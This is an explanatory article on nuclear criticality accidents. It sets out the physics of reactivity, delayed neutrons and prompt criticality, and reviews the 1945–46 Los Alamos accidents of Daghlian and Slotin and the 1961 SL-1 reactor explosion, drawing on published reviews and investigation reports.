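# Criticality accidents and operating close to a runaway threshold

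## How a fission chain reaction crosses into runaway growth

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction in uranium or plutonium that is being processed, moved or tested. It is not a nuclear explosion. Typically a tank of solution foams or warms up, sometimes people nearby see a blue flash, and the equipment can usually be used again after cleaning. The harm comes from neutrons and gamma rays. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a white paper by the Education Committee of the American Nuclear Society's criticality safety division (NCSD), estimates that an accident of 10¹⁷ fissions delivers about 20,000 rads one foot away. The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a few hundred over the whole body can kill. The heat from those fissions would only bring about ten litres of cold water close to boiling.

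Most of what outsiders know about these accidents comes from *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a joint American and Russian work published by Los Alamos National Laboratory. It describes sixty accidents. The earliest happened at Los Alamos in February 1945, six years after the discovery of fission, and the latest at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, in September 1999.

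### Fission and the multiplication factor

When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, or fission, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape the material, some are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, and some cause further fissions.

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation. If k is 0.9, a hundred fissions lead to ninety, then to eighty-one, and the reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself and the system is critical. Power stations run at k = 1 for months on end, so criticality alone is not an emergency. If k is above 1, the reaction grows like compound interest. Reactivity, defined as (k − 1)/k, measures how far a system is from critical. A k of 1.002 means a reactivity of about 0.2%.

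The speed of growth also depends on the generation time, the average time from one fission to the next. In solid metal, a neutron causes the next fission in only about ten nanoseconds (billionths of a second). In a water solution, it first bounces around among hydrogen atoms and takes closer to a ten-thousandth of a second.

### What raises k

Adding material raises k, because a neutron in a bigger lump has more nuclei to hit before it reaches the surface. In April 1952 a Los Alamos team was stacking enriched uranium plates by remote control, each 267 mm across and 8 mm thick. Nine and ten plates had been safe, but the eleventh brought the total to 92.4 kg, and the stack went supercritical and produced 1.5 × 10¹⁶ fissions. Two people had independently made the same error in the calculation.

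Shape matters because neutrons escape through the surface, while fission goes on throughout the volume. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, so it needs the least material to become critical. McLaughlin and colleagues reconstructed a January 1958 accident at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium works in the Urals, where a solution containing 22 kg of uranium-235 lay in a layer about a fifth as deep as it was wide. They estimate that a sphere of the same solution would have needed only about 5.2 kg of uranium-235 to become critical. Engineers use this effect when they build tanks so narrow that the solution in them cannot become critical, a design they call favourable geometry.

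A reflector is material around the core that sends escaping neutrons back in. In February 1957, staff at Los Alamos moved a large mass of graphite and polyethylene close to Lady Godiva, a bare uranium sphere used to make short neutron bursts, in order to irradiate the material. The next burst was about twelve times the usual size and wrecked the machine. A reflector's effect depends on the core inside it and is easy to misjudge. At the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow in February 1971, researchers had found that replacing an iron reflector with a beryllium one raised reactivity by just 0.8%. They then rearranged the fuel, and the supervisor assumed that the replacement would still make little difference, but with the new core it raised reactivity by about 10%. When he switched on the pump that filled the tank with water, he and a visiting scientist each received about 1,500 rem to the feet (for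 gamma rays, a rem is roughly a rad).

Water and other hydrogen-rich substances also raise k, because collisions with hydrogen slow down the fast neutrons that fission releases. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split a uranium-235 or plutonium-239 nucleus. A material that slows neutrons is called a moderator, and it reduces the amount of fuel a chain reaction needs. The plutonium core in the two fatal Los Alamos accidents of 1945 and 1946 was a 6.2 kg ball of metal, and it still needed a reflector to go critical. In a Mayak storage vessel in 1953, about 0.8 kg of plutonium in 31 litres of solution was enough.

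Moderation can also make fuel more dangerous when it is spread out. Another Kurchatov team was measuring how many highly enriched fuel rods it took to reach criticality under water. With the rods 7.2 mm apart they needed 1,790. At 14.4 mm they needed 260, since each rod had more water around it to slow the neutrons. In May 1971, with the tightest arrangement in the tank and the experiment over, the supervisor ordered the water drained through the emergency valve, which was much faster than the usual one. The rush of water made the plastic plate under the rods sag, the rods splayed apart towards the most reactive spacing, and the chain reaction ran away. Two of the four people in the room died.

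### Delayed neutrons and the dollar

With a generation time of ten nanoseconds and nothing else to slow the growth, any metal system even slightly above critical would run away before anyone could touch a control. Reactors are workable only because a small share of neutrons arrives late.

More than 99% of the neutrons from a fission are prompt, meaning they appear at once. The rest are delayed neutrons, which certain fission fragments emit when they decay, seconds to minutes later. The standard textbook values for the delayed fraction are about 0.65% for uranium-235 and about 0.21% for plutonium-239.

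In a uranium assembly that is exactly critical, prompt neutrons alone give a k of 0.9935. Because this is below 1, a chain of prompt fissions dies out after about 150 fissions on average. Each chain leaves enough unstable fragments, on average, for one delayed neutron to start the next chain. The rate of the whole reaction therefore depends on how quickly the fragments decay. Only 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed, by about 13 seconds, but they raise the average generation time from ten nanoseconds to nearly a tenth of a second, some eight million times longer.

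When k rises slightly above 1, the prompt chains get longer and each leaves slightly more than one delayed neutron behind on average. The power climbs, but only at the pace of the decays that release those neutrons. As k rises further, the chains lengthen faster and faster. Halfway through the band that the delayed neutrons provide, the average chain is twice as long as at critical, and with 1% of the band left it is a hundred times as long. At a reactivity of 0.65%, called prompt critical, the prompt neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves. The delayed neutrons no longer matter, and the power grows at a rate set by the prompt neutron generation time.

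The distance from critical to prompt critical is one dollar of reactivity, and a cent is a hundredth of that. The unit is useful because it expresses reactivity relative to the prompt critical threshold, whatever the fuel. The amount of reactivity in a dollar varies a little between reactors. For SL-1, a small American reactor, McLaughlin and colleagues equate 3% reactivity with about four dollars, or 0.75% per dollar. That is slightly above the textbook figure because delayed neutrons start out slower than prompt ones, so fewer of them leak away.

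A dollar of reactivity is only about a third as large in plutonium-239 as in uranium-235. Plutonium-239 has fewer neutrons per proton and releases more of them at the moment of fission, so its fragments have a smaller neutron surplus, and fewer of them are the kinds that later emit a neutron. The same mistake, such as dropping a brick on a core, therefore adds roughly three times as many dollars to a plutonium assembly as to a uranium one.

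Even in uranium, the band between critical and prompt critical can be physically tiny. At Oak Ridge in February 1956, researchers were working with a uranium solution 130 mm deep in a tank 0.76 m wide. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that one millimetre of depth separated critical from prompt critical in that tank. When a cadmium safety sheet dropped into the solution to shut it down, it probably set up waves that met and briefly piled up the liquid. The solution went about two dollars beyond prompt critical, and some of it landed on the floor.

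### Doubling times in metal and in a tank

If the metal assembly Lady Godiva, with a generation time of ten nanoseconds, is five cents past prompt critical, each prompt generation is larger than the last by a fraction of 0.05 × 0.0065, or 0.000325. The reaction therefore doubles every ln 2/0.000325, or about 2,100, generations, which takes 21 microseconds. Forty-odd doublings take the assembly from a single neutron to 10¹⁶ fissions, so the whole process lasts about a millisecond, mostly at power levels too low to notice, while a person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a flash.

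The figures fit what the Los Alamos staff saw when they deliberately ran Godiva a few cents past prompt critical. A normal burst released about 10¹⁶ fissions in some 100 microseconds. The mechanism that pulled the sphere apart took 40 milliseconds, several hundred times too long to affect the burst. By then the uranium had heated up and expanded, which ended the reaction. At ten cents past prompt critical, the doubling time falls to about 11 microseconds, and around there the shock of the sudden heating began to damage the structure.

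The same calculation for plutonium gives 66 microseconds at five cents, which is slower because five cents is a smaller step in k for plutonium. Plutonium's narrow band makes it easier to add a given number of cents, but it doesn't make the reaction faster at that number.

The best series of numbers from a real accident below prompt critical comes from a fuel plant in Novosibirsk, Russia, where uranium had built up over years in two tanks. In May 1997 the tanks went through six excursions over about 26 hours. An excursion is an episode, accidental or deliberate, in which the power of a supercritical system rises, peaks and falls back to a low level. For three of the six, McLaughlin and colleagues worked out doubling times and reactivities from the response of radiation alarms on three floors and the thickness of the concrete between them. The last column below is calculated from their doubling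 times.

| Excursion | Reactivity | Doubling time | Total fissions | Growth in one minute at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May, 10:55 | 67 cents | 1.5 seconds | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ | about a trillionfold |
| 15 May, 18:50 | 9 cents | 77 seconds | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 times |
| 15 May, 22:05 | 5 cents | 147 seconds | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 times |

Going from 5 to 9 cents nearly doubles the reactivity and roughly halves the doubling time. Going from 9 to 67 cents multiplies the reactivity by seven but cuts the doubling time fiftyfold. By then the prompt chains are about three times as long as at critical, and power rises so fast that fragments that take a minute to decay contribute almost nothing. The fragments that decay within a second or so determine how fast the power grows. Growth is slow enough to make reactors manageable only near the bottom of the range between critical and prompt critical.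 None of the three excursions reached prompt critical, but at 67 cents an operator would have had a few seconds at best.

The standard equation for uranium-235 converts the three doubling times in the table to almost exactly the listed reactivities of 67, 9 and 5 cents. The analysts therefore most likely estimated the doubling times from the alarms and computed the reactivities from them. The series illustrates the theory well, but it is not an independent test of it.

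The growth rate also jumps much more sharply at prompt critical in metal than in solution. In CRAC and SILENE, French experiments that deliberately set off excursions of many sizes in uranium solutions, McLaughlin and colleagues see no significant difference between the power history at 90 cents and the one at $1.10. This is because neutron generations are longer in solution than in metal. In a solution with a generation time of a ten-thousandth of a second, the doubling time falls from about a third of a second at 90 cents to a little under a tenth of a second at $1.10. In metal, it falls from about a quarter of a second to 11 microseconds.

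A system above critical does nothing until a neutron starts a chain. Uranium metal emits few neutrons, so Godiva's operators would routinely set the sphere at about 70 cents and wait for the reaction to begin. In February 1954, apparently by mistake, someone added more reactivity during that wait. When a chain started, the assembly was well past the intended point, and the burst was about six times the average. Power readings give little warning in such a case, because they stay near zero while the system moves further past the threshold.

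### The record of accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues sort their sixty accidents by whether the people involved were trying to get near criticality. Nobody tries to do so in process plants, which dissolve, purify and shape fissile material. Workers there are rarely specialists in the physics, and they often stand within arm's reach of the vessel. Of the 22 process accidents, thirteen happened in Russia, seven in the United States and one each in Britain and Japan. They killed nine people. All but one, which involved plutonium metal ingots, happened in solutions or slurries. This is unsurprising because wet systems need little fuel to become critical and liquid easily ends up in the wrong container.

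The remaining 38 accidents occurred in experiments and research reactors, where staff approached criticality on purpose, usually from behind shielding or at a distance. Five of these were in working reactors and 33 in facilities for testing assemblies. Twelve people died, three of them at SL-1.

The sixty accidents exclude excursions in large power reactors, such as Chernobyl. The authors describe their list of process accidents as complete, to the best of their knowledge, for Russia, the United States, Britain and Japan. They make no such claim for other countries that have processed fissile material, such as France, China or India. Such a list can miss many accidents. The 1989 edition included eight process accidents but missed twelve that had already happened in the Soviet Union. Those reached the published record only after Russian and American specialists began working together in the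 1990s.

In October 2020, the NCSD Education Committee listed the 1999 accident at Tokaimura as the last reported anywhere, and a 1978 accident as the last in the United States. In March 2026, the American Nuclear Society also gave 1999 as the date of the last accident and put the world total at 22, the first in 1953 (ANS 2026). That total covers only process plants, though the wording suggests otherwise, so it leaves out the fatal accidents at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946.

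On 3 December 2026, an incident with "serious consequences" occurred during scheduled work at the Russian nuclear research centre in the Nizhny Novgorod region, according to Reuters' *Russian nuclear research centre reports serious incident, no risk to the public* (2026). This is the institute at Sarov where experimenters had criticality accidents in 1953, 1963 and 1997. The centre did not identify the kind of incident in its statement, so it cannot yet be counted as a criticality accident.

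## Assembling a core by hand: Los Alamos, 1945 and 1946

To design a bomb, the physicists at Los Alamos had to know how much plutonium or enriched uranium it takes to reach criticality, and how much a reflector reduces that amount. They found out by building near-critical assemblies on a table. Someone would set down a core, add reflector around it piece by piece, and watch neutron counters, which count faster as k approaches 1. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) credits the wartime experiments with providing information the Manhattan Project needed to succeed.

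In June 1945, before the work had killed anyone, a team was letting water into a tank around 35 kg of uranium cubes when the cubes went critical, before the water had covered them. Stratton (1967), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, the first edition of the Los Alamos review, notes that the experiment had no emergency shutdown and that the inlet and drain valves were 15 feet apart. The team needed five or ten seconds to make the experiment safe, and two of them received 66 rep each (an older unit, close to the rad).

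At about the same time, the physicist Robert Wilson watched a colleague stack cubes of uranium hydride on a wooden table beside a single neutron counter, and noticed that the counter was dead. According to APS News' *May 21, 1946* (2014), the counter lit up as soon as they restored its power, and a few more cubes would have taken the stack past critical. Wilson complained to Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, but had to leave the next day for the first atomic bomb test and did not pursue the matter.

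### Daghlian and the tungsten carbide bricks

Both fatal accidents happened with the same core, a 6.2 kg ball of plutonium about 9 cm across. It was made of two hemispheres with a nickel coating 0.13 mm thick.

On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian, who had joined the critical assemblies group as a graduate student, was checking how much tungsten carbide would make this core critical. The only other person present was a guard, who took no part in the experiment. Each brick weighed 4.4 kg, and the stack would have weighed 236 kg with its last brick, or about 54 bricks in all. As Daghlian moved that brick over the top, he saw from the counters that it would make the assembly supercritical. He pulled his hand back, and the brick slipped and fell onto the middle of the stack.

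Daghlian pushed the brick off and then took the rest of the stack apart. McLaughlin and colleagues put the yield at about 10¹⁶ fissions, Daghlian's dose at 510 rem and the guard's at about 50. They write that Daghlian died 28 days after the accident. APS News gives 25 days, which fits the date of death in most biographies, 15 September.

Sources disagree on whether Daghlian broke a rule by working alone. A physicist whose recollections appear in *Critical Assemblies* (2021) remembers that it was against the rules, and adds that Daghlian did not know how slippery the big tungsten carbide blocks were. Malenfant (1996) writes in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* that the laboratory introduced the ban on solo work after the accident. The ban may have started as an informal understanding and later become a written rule.

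### Slotin and the beryllium shell

Louis Slotin, a Canadian who had led the assembly of the core for the first bomb test, took over the group. By May 1946 he was about to leave for the Bikini Atoll tests and then a post in Chicago. Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room, wrote the best account of Slotin's accident a week later, in a report that Malenfant reprints.

Schreiber and a colleague named Perlman had gone to the laboratory in Pajarito Canyon on 21 May to check components for the Bikini tests. Alvin Graves, who was to do experiments in Slotin's absence, asked Slotin to show him a critical assembly. Slotin said he didn't have the right materials, then remembered that the plutonium cores for Bikini were in the room and offered to do an assembly "in about two minutes" with a beryllium reflector. Schreiber joked that he would leave if it took two minutes and stay if it took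 half an hour.

The core sat in a hollow beryllium hemisphere. Slotin had to lower a second hemisphere over it, close enough for the counters to show the reaction building up, without closing the gap. He hooked his left thumb into a hole at the top of the upper hemisphere and rested one edge on the lower one. The opposite edge rested on the tip of a screwdriver, which he worked outwards with his right hand. The screwdriver slipped and the upper hemisphere dropped shut.

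Normal practice was to leave shims between the two hemispheres so that the upper one could not fall all the way. Schreiber wrote that the wedges Slotin had provided failed. Oettingen (2018), in *Criticality analysis of the Louis Slotin accident*, and Wellerstein (2016), in *The blue flash*, both write that Slotin had taken the shim out just before the accident. Schreiber was working on something else about 15 feet away and admitted that he could not swear to the details, so the later accounts are probably right.

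Schreiber turned at a noise or sudden movement, saw a blue flash around the beryllium and felt a wave of heat. At the same instant Slotin flipped the shell off, which ended the reaction. It had produced 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions, about a third of Daghlian's total, but eight people were in the room. McLaughlin and colleagues list their doses as 2,100, 360, 250, 160, 110, 65, 47 and 37 rem. Slotin died nine days later. Graves, who was standing just behind him, recovered after some weeks in hospital.

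These doses are reconstructions. In 1967 Stratton estimated 800 rep for Daghlian and 900 for Slotin. Daghlian's estimate has since fallen, and Slotin's has more than doubled. Part of the change comes from the switch to the rem, which gives neutrons extra weight, but that alone would not move the two estimates in opposite directions.

One of the eight was Patrick Cleary, a security guard ordered to keep the plutonium in sight. In a statement that Wellerstein found in an archive, Cleary said he had not known what the sphere was. He ran for the hills when he saw the flash, then had to return and wait for a replacement.

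The core became known as the "demon core". Wellerstein found that the laboratory held it back for the third Bikini test, which never took place, and in the summer of 1946 melted it down and used the plutonium in another core. APS News instead repeats the common story that it was detonated in a test at Bikini weeks after the 1946 accident.

### Whether the assemblies passed prompt critical

Merely going critical would have done little harm at the low power of these experiments, but popular accounts are vague on this point. APS News says Daghlian's brick set off "a critical reaction". *The Death of Louis Slotin*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says Slotin was holding apart two halves of the plutonium core, which then touched and "went critical". The plutonium halves were actually together throughout, and only the beryllium moved.

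Stratton concluded that neither assembly had gone more than 10 or 12 cents beyond prompt critical. He based this limit on the plutonium's nickel coating, which survived both accidents, and on bursts in Godiva, the bare uranium sphere, which had shown how violently metal expands at a given excess above prompt critical.

He also estimated that each degree of heating takes about 0.36 cents out of the core as the metal expands. A core that starts 10 cents above prompt critical heats by some 56 degrees, until it is about 10 cents below. This limits the first spike to 1.8 × 10¹⁵ fissions and ends it within a few thousandths of a second. The reaction continues because the fragments from the spike go on releasing delayed neutrons, each of which starts a long chain. Power levels off, at a rate Stratton put near 10¹⁶ fissions per second, and stays there until something removes the reflector.

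By those figures, Daghlian received four-fifths of his exposure in the 0.8 seconds it took him to push the brick off. Both men's quick reactions spared other people a good deal of radiation, though neither man could have reacted in time to stop the spike.

The short duration of Slotin's excursion is good evidence that the assembly passed prompt critical. McLaughlin and colleagues think he removed the shell in under half a second. If the assembly had reached only 90 cents, its power would have doubled about every quarter of a second. Even starting from ten billion fissions a second, which is generous for a small neutron source, it would have needed around twenty doublings, or five seconds, to release 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions. To release that many in half a second, it must have passed prompt critical or come within about a cent of it. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that it exceeded prompt critical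 by about 10 cents.

It is less certain that Daghlian's assembly went prompt critical. McLaughlin and colleagues call it "superprompt critical", and Stratton agrees. But in October 1945 the laboratory repeated the experiment to measure the dose, and the rerun produced 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions without exceeding about 60 cents of reactivity. A yield of this size therefore doesn't require prompt criticality if the assembly stays together long enough. Stratton's reconstruction has the brick in place for under a second, while McLaughlin and colleagues think several seconds is reasonable. The assembly more likely did go prompt critical, because Daghlian acted quickly, but nobody can check because he dismantled the stack.

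### The last millimetre and the operator's hand

Oettingen rebuilt Slotin's accident in a computer model that follows individual neutrons through the core, the beryllium, the table and the people. He did not know the exact make-up of the plutonium, which affects k. He therefore adjusted the share of plutonium-240, an isotope that fissions less readily, until the closed assembly was 10 cents above prompt critical, the excess given by McLaughlin and colleagues. This took 4.55% plutonium-240 with one standard set of nuclear data and 3.5% with another. Because Oettingen assumed prompt criticality in setting up the model, his results are not further evidence for it.

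The model does show how small the distances were. These are his values of k with the first data set, in which a dollar is a change in k of about 0.0021. The values in dollars and cents are calculated from them.

| Arrangement | k | Distance from critical |
|---|---|---|
| Core without any beryllium | 0.746 | far below |
| Lower hemisphere only | 0.851 | far below |
| Upper shell tilted open by 0.28–0.29° | 1.000 | critical |
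| Shell closed, Slotin absent | 1.0002 | about 7 cents above |
| Shell closed, his hand raised 5 cm | 1.0010 | about 50 cents above |
| Shell closed, his hand on it | 1.0023 | $1.10 above |

The upper shell in the model is 22.8 cm across, so at the critical angle its raised edge is about 1.1 mm above the lower hemisphere. A loose shell falls that far in roughly 15 milliseconds.

Slotin's body added about a dollar of reactivity, because the hydrogen in flesh reflects neutrons back into the core. His left hand accounted for more than half of that. Graves and Dwight Young, who was also near the table, made no measurable difference. Oettingen concludes that the assembly would have stayed below prompt critical if Slotin's hand had been a little further away.

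That conclusion doesn't depend heavily on his assumption. If Stratton is right that the excess was at most 12 cents, removing a hand worth around 60 cents of reactivity puts the assembly below prompt critical whatever the exact excess was. The positions are still guesswork, as Oettingen acknowledges. The photograph of the re-enactment and the sketch Slotin made after the accident show him in different places.

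### Why skill could not make the arrangement safe

Slotin was probably the most experienced person in the world at this kind of work. His skill would have made a slip less likely, but it did not limit the consequences of one.

The reflector was above the core in both experiments, so any part of it that an operator dropped would fall toward the core and add reactivity. In Slotin's case a single moving part controlled more than seventy dollars of reactivity, and he was using a screwdriver to stop it within a dollar or two of critical. The laboratory had already run an experiment, the Dragon, in which gravity also made the assembly safe again. A slug of uranium fell through a hole in a larger uranium assembly, which was briefly supercritical as the slug passed through and safe once it had dropped out at the bottom.

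The operator's hands and body also reflected neutrons into the core, so a counter reading taken while he leaned over the assembly applied only to that posture, and he had to move to make the next adjustment.

Once the reflector was in place, only the experimenter could remove it. Schreiber doubted that any automatic device he had seen at Los Alamos could have prevented the accident, because the neutrons multiplied too fast. He was also wary of relying on remote control alone. If nobody had been there to knock the shell off, as Slotin did, he thought the burst might have turned into a real explosion, unless the machine had its own way to come apart quickly.

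### The nine months between the accidents

After Daghlian's death, the only new procedure Malenfant records is a ban on doing hazardous experiments alone. Slotin complied with it. Schreiber wrote that the existing rules had been "nominally complied with", with the counters running and enough observers present.

The extra people in the room could have helped only by objecting before the slip. None did, and Schreiber held everyone present except Perlman and Cleary equally responsible, since the rest knew enough to protest. Malenfant counts only two of the eight as directly involved in the demonstration. Five had other duties in the room, and the eighth was Cleary. Schreiber thought only the people needed for the assembly should have stayed.

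Slotin's temperament alone does not explain the second accident, because the other physicists in the room let the demonstration go ahead, and one of them had asked for it. He may well have been reckless. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) includes the story that at Oak Ridge he swam into a reactor pool over a weekend to make a repair underwater. Enrico Fermi is supposed to have warned him about the work. Accounts differ on whether Fermi gave him perhaps an even chance of surviving it or said he would be dead within a year.

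Looking back from Slotin's accident, Malenfant blames the management. He finds it negligent over both the two oversized bursts in the Dragon experiment and Daghlian's accident, because it failed to see that the work needed effective safety controls and proper procedures. That seems the better explanation, since Daghlian's accident had shown that a dropped piece of reflector could kill, and nine months later people were still holding reflectors over a core by hand. Nobody had planned Slotin's demonstration or rehearsed it without the plutonium, as Schreiber thought they should have.

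He expected another rule to prevent nothing. Instead, he recommended sending the plan for each new assembly in advance to several colleagues, any of whom could veto it, and having observers whose job was to stop anything that looked dangerous. He also suggested moving people off assembly work as soon as they stopped being nervous about it.

### The move to a quarter of a mile

The laboratory banned hand assembly after Slotin's accident. *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site* (Paxton, 1983) describes how the designers then chose to protect operators with distance instead of thick walls, and to build simple machines with a few movements instead of robots that copied the human hand. The first remote laboratory, named Kiva after the ceremonial chambers of the Hopi, began work in April 1947, with its control room a quarter of a mile away.

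They also decided that gravity was the most reliable way to make a machine fail safely. On Topsy, one of the first machines, a hydraulic lift raised the core from below into its reflector, so the core's weight would pull it out if the lift failed. Management had to approve a detailed procedure before each experiment, and any member of the crew could stop the work.

McLaughlin and colleagues list seven more accidental bursts in Los Alamos critical assemblies between 1951 and 1962, each with more fissions than either fatal accident. But Paxton wrote in 1983 that critical assembly work there had caused no death or disabling radiation injury in 35 years. Los Alamos National Laboratory staff estimated that the operators' distance from the assemblies, with some added shielding in places, would protect people even from a burst of 10¹⁹ fissions, a thousand times Daghlian's. Elsewhere, accidents with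 metal assemblies killed two people at the Soviet weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 in 1968 and one at Sarov in 1997, all of whom were close to the assemblies.

The burst of February 1951 shows how much the operators' safety depended on distance. A team had finished measuring two large pieces of uranium under water and triggered the emergency shutdown, which lifted one piece out so fast that the rush of water swung the two closer together, and they went prompt critical. The burst released about 10¹⁷ fissions, ten times as many as the one that killed Daghlian. The operators were a quarter of a mile away and saw a cloud of vapour on their television screen. Two days later they were using the building again.

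## One control rod that could start the reactor alone: SL-1, 1961

By 1947 Los Alamos had moved its operators a quarter of a mile from the critical assemblies, but people who maintained reactors still worked directly above shut-down cores. On the evening of 3 January 1961, three American servicemen were reassembling the control rod drives of SL-1, a small Army reactor at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho. The central rod came up about 20 inches (51 cm) instead of a few inches. The reactor went far beyond prompt critical, the point at which a chain reaction can grow without delayed neutrons, and all three men died.

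### A small core with five rods

In 1955 the Department of Defense asked for a nuclear plant that could supply remote bases with heat and electricity. Argonne National Laboratory designed SL-1 as the prototype and started it up in August 1958. It produced 3 MW of heat and about 200 kW of electricity. From February 1959 a contractor, Combustion Engineering, ran it for the Atomic Energy Commission, with military crews at the controls.

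The core stood in water in a steel vessel 14.5 feet (4.4 m) high. Its 40 assemblies of aluminium-clad uranium plates held 14 kg of uranium-235. It had only five control rods, one in the middle and four around it, which contained cadmium, a strong neutron absorber. The rods kept k below 1 when they were fully down, and the operators raised k by pulling them up. The vessel had room for 59 assemblies and four more rods, but Argonne had settled on the smaller core and didn't expect to need the extra rods.

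The central rod had so much effect because neutrons in the middle of a core have fuel on every side, while those near the edge easily leak out. In an early test, Argonne loaded a block of only 16 assemblies, four by four, without the boron that the finished core would contain. The block went critical with the side rods fully in and the central rod raised 14 to 14.5 inches. The centre of the full core was thus close to a complete reactor in itself, controlled by a single rod.

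The board that investigated the accident concluded in the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961) that raising the central rod alone could have made SL-1 critical at any time since its first start-up. The people running the reactor had the evidence for this from physics tests in September 1960, when they measured the central rod by itself, although in normal operation they raised all five rods together. General Electric, which took the wreck apart, reported in its *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) that the cold core went critical with the central rod at 14.3 inches.

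### The evening shift's job

The operators had shut SL-1 down for maintenance on 23 December and planned to restart it on 4 January. The only work on the core was to slide 44 cobalt flux wires between the fuel plates. The wires become radioactive in proportion to the neutrons that hit them, so they would show where the power was highest. To reach the core, the crew had to remove the control rod drives, which sat over openings in the vessel's lid.

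One shift removed the drives in the early hours of 3 January, and the day shift installed the wires under Combustion Engineering's supervision. The evening shift, which started at 4 p.m., had to put the drives back. It consisted of a chief operator, an operator-mechanic and a trainee, and nobody from Combustion Engineering was present.

Each rod hung from a toothed rack that the drive moved up and down. While the drive was off, a C-clamp held the rack up, with the rod about three inches above its lowest position. To finish the job, someone had to lift the rod about two inches with a handling tool, take off the clamp and lower the rod again. The training procedure set a four-inch limit on raising the rod during disassembly but gave no reason. Both qualified men had done the same job at least four times before.

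### From 16.7 inches to 20

General Electric estimated that the core became critical when the central rod reached 16.7 inches and prompt critical at 17.6 inches. An ordinary, unhurried pull covers that distance, about 0.9 inches (23 mm), in about 20 milliseconds. Investigators found the rod at 20 inches, which corresponds to a reactivity of about 2.4%, or $3.40.

These positions are uncertain because nobody had measured the central rod alone since Combustion Engineering added cadmium to the core in November 1960. Combustion Engineering's *SL-1 Reactor Accident on January 3, 1961* (1961), an interim report, gives 17.3 inches for critical and 19.5 for prompt critical, based on calibrations in which each inch of rod travel had less effect. By both sets of figures, the rod was well over a foot above its resting place when the accident began.

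With the rod at 20 inches, the power doubled roughly every 2.8 milliseconds. General Electric assumed in its simulations that the core was producing a few hundred watts as it passed critical. The power then doubled about 25 times in some 70 milliseconds to reach its peak of 19,000 MW, more than 6,000 times the reactor's rated power. The burst released 130 megawatt-seconds, as much heat as SL-1 produced in 43 seconds of normal running. No instrument recorded the power, so the peak is calculated from the measured energy and the shape of bursts in SPERT, a series of test reactors that engineers deliberately ran into excursions.

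Steam ended the burst by pushing water out of the core. The water had been slowing the neutrons, so k fell below 1 as it left. But steam starts to form only about three milliseconds after the surface of a fuel plate is hot enough to boil water, and in that time the power more than doubled. Most of the heat was still inside the plates. At the peak, the middle of the hottest plates had reached about 2,060°C, hot enough to vaporise the fuel, while their outer surfaces had not yet melted. Shortly afterwards, about 5% of the plate area in the 16 central assemblies vaporised, and plates melted right through in about a fifth of the core.

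About seven feet of water stood above the core, with an air space between the water and the bolted lid. The steam, at roughly 500 pounds per square inch, drove the water upwards like a piston, and it hit the lid at 160 feet per second (about 175 km/h). The sudden stop raised the pressure to about 10,000 pounds per square inch. The same effect, called water hammer, makes a pipe bang when someone shuts a tap quickly. The blow sheared off the connecting pipes and threw the vessel nine feet into the air before it dropped back into place. All this took two to four seconds from the start of the lift.

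General Electric had not expected such a small burst to do so much mechanical damage. Less than 1% of its energy went into moving things. The company concluded that the most destructive effects would not have occurred in an open tank.

The blast shot the heavy shield plugs out of the lid, and some of them stuck in the ceiling. It killed two of the men at once. The third died of a head wound about two hours later, shortly after rescuers carried him out of a room where the radiation was around 1,000 roentgens an hour (for gamma rays, a roentgen is close to a rad). All three died of their injuries rather than of radiation, which had killed Daghlian and Slotin. Of the several hundred people who worked on the recovery in the first week, 22 received between 3 and 27 roentgens.

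### Fifty megawatt-seconds or 130

In 1961 the Board put the energy at 50 megawatt-seconds "or more", less than half of General Electric's figure. It based this estimate on a single fragment of fuel that had lodged in a victim's clothing. Analysts measured the fragment's yttrium-91, a fission product, and scaled the result up to all the uranium in the core, which gave 1.5 × 10¹⁸ fissions. The Board also had estimates of 100 to 500 megawatt-seconds, based on airborne radioactivity and comparisons with deliberate excursions, but it thought 150 to 200 megawatt-seconds would have caused much more drastic blast damage.

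General Electric had far better evidence because it recovered most of the flux wires that the day shift had installed in the core. They gave a direct measurement of 130 megawatt-seconds, give or take 10, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ fissions, some 400 times Daghlian's total. A single piece of fuel was a poor sample of a core in which 16 of the 40 assemblies had produced 60% of the energy. The two reports do not really conflict, since the Board had offered its figure of 50 as a minimum and 130 is less than three times that. Molten and vaporised aluminium also reacted with water, which released further energy, probably no more than a quarter of the nuclear total.

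### Missing boron and sticking rods

The reactor had been deteriorating for more than a year. Its core contained boron as a burnable poison, which absorbs neutrons and is used up at about the same rate as the fuel, so reactivity stays roughly level. Argonne had planned to mix the boron into the fuel, but because of manufacturing problems it instead welded thin strips of aluminium and boron to the sides of the fuel assemblies.

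In 1959 inspectors noticed that the strips were bowing between the welds. By August 1960 large pieces of them were missing, and the central assemblies had become extremely hard to pull out by hand, which knocked off more boron. After reviewing the problem, the contractor's staff recommended ending the inspections and continuing to run the reactor. They estimated from the unexpected gain in reactivity that about 18% of the boron was gone, although Combustion Engineering later called that kind of estimate unreliable.

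The loss reduced the shutdown margin, the amount by which the core is below critical with every rod fully in. Combustion Engineering calculated that it fell from 3.4% at the start to 2.1% in September 1960. In November the staff put cadmium strips into two of the empty rod slots, which raised the margin to 2.9%.

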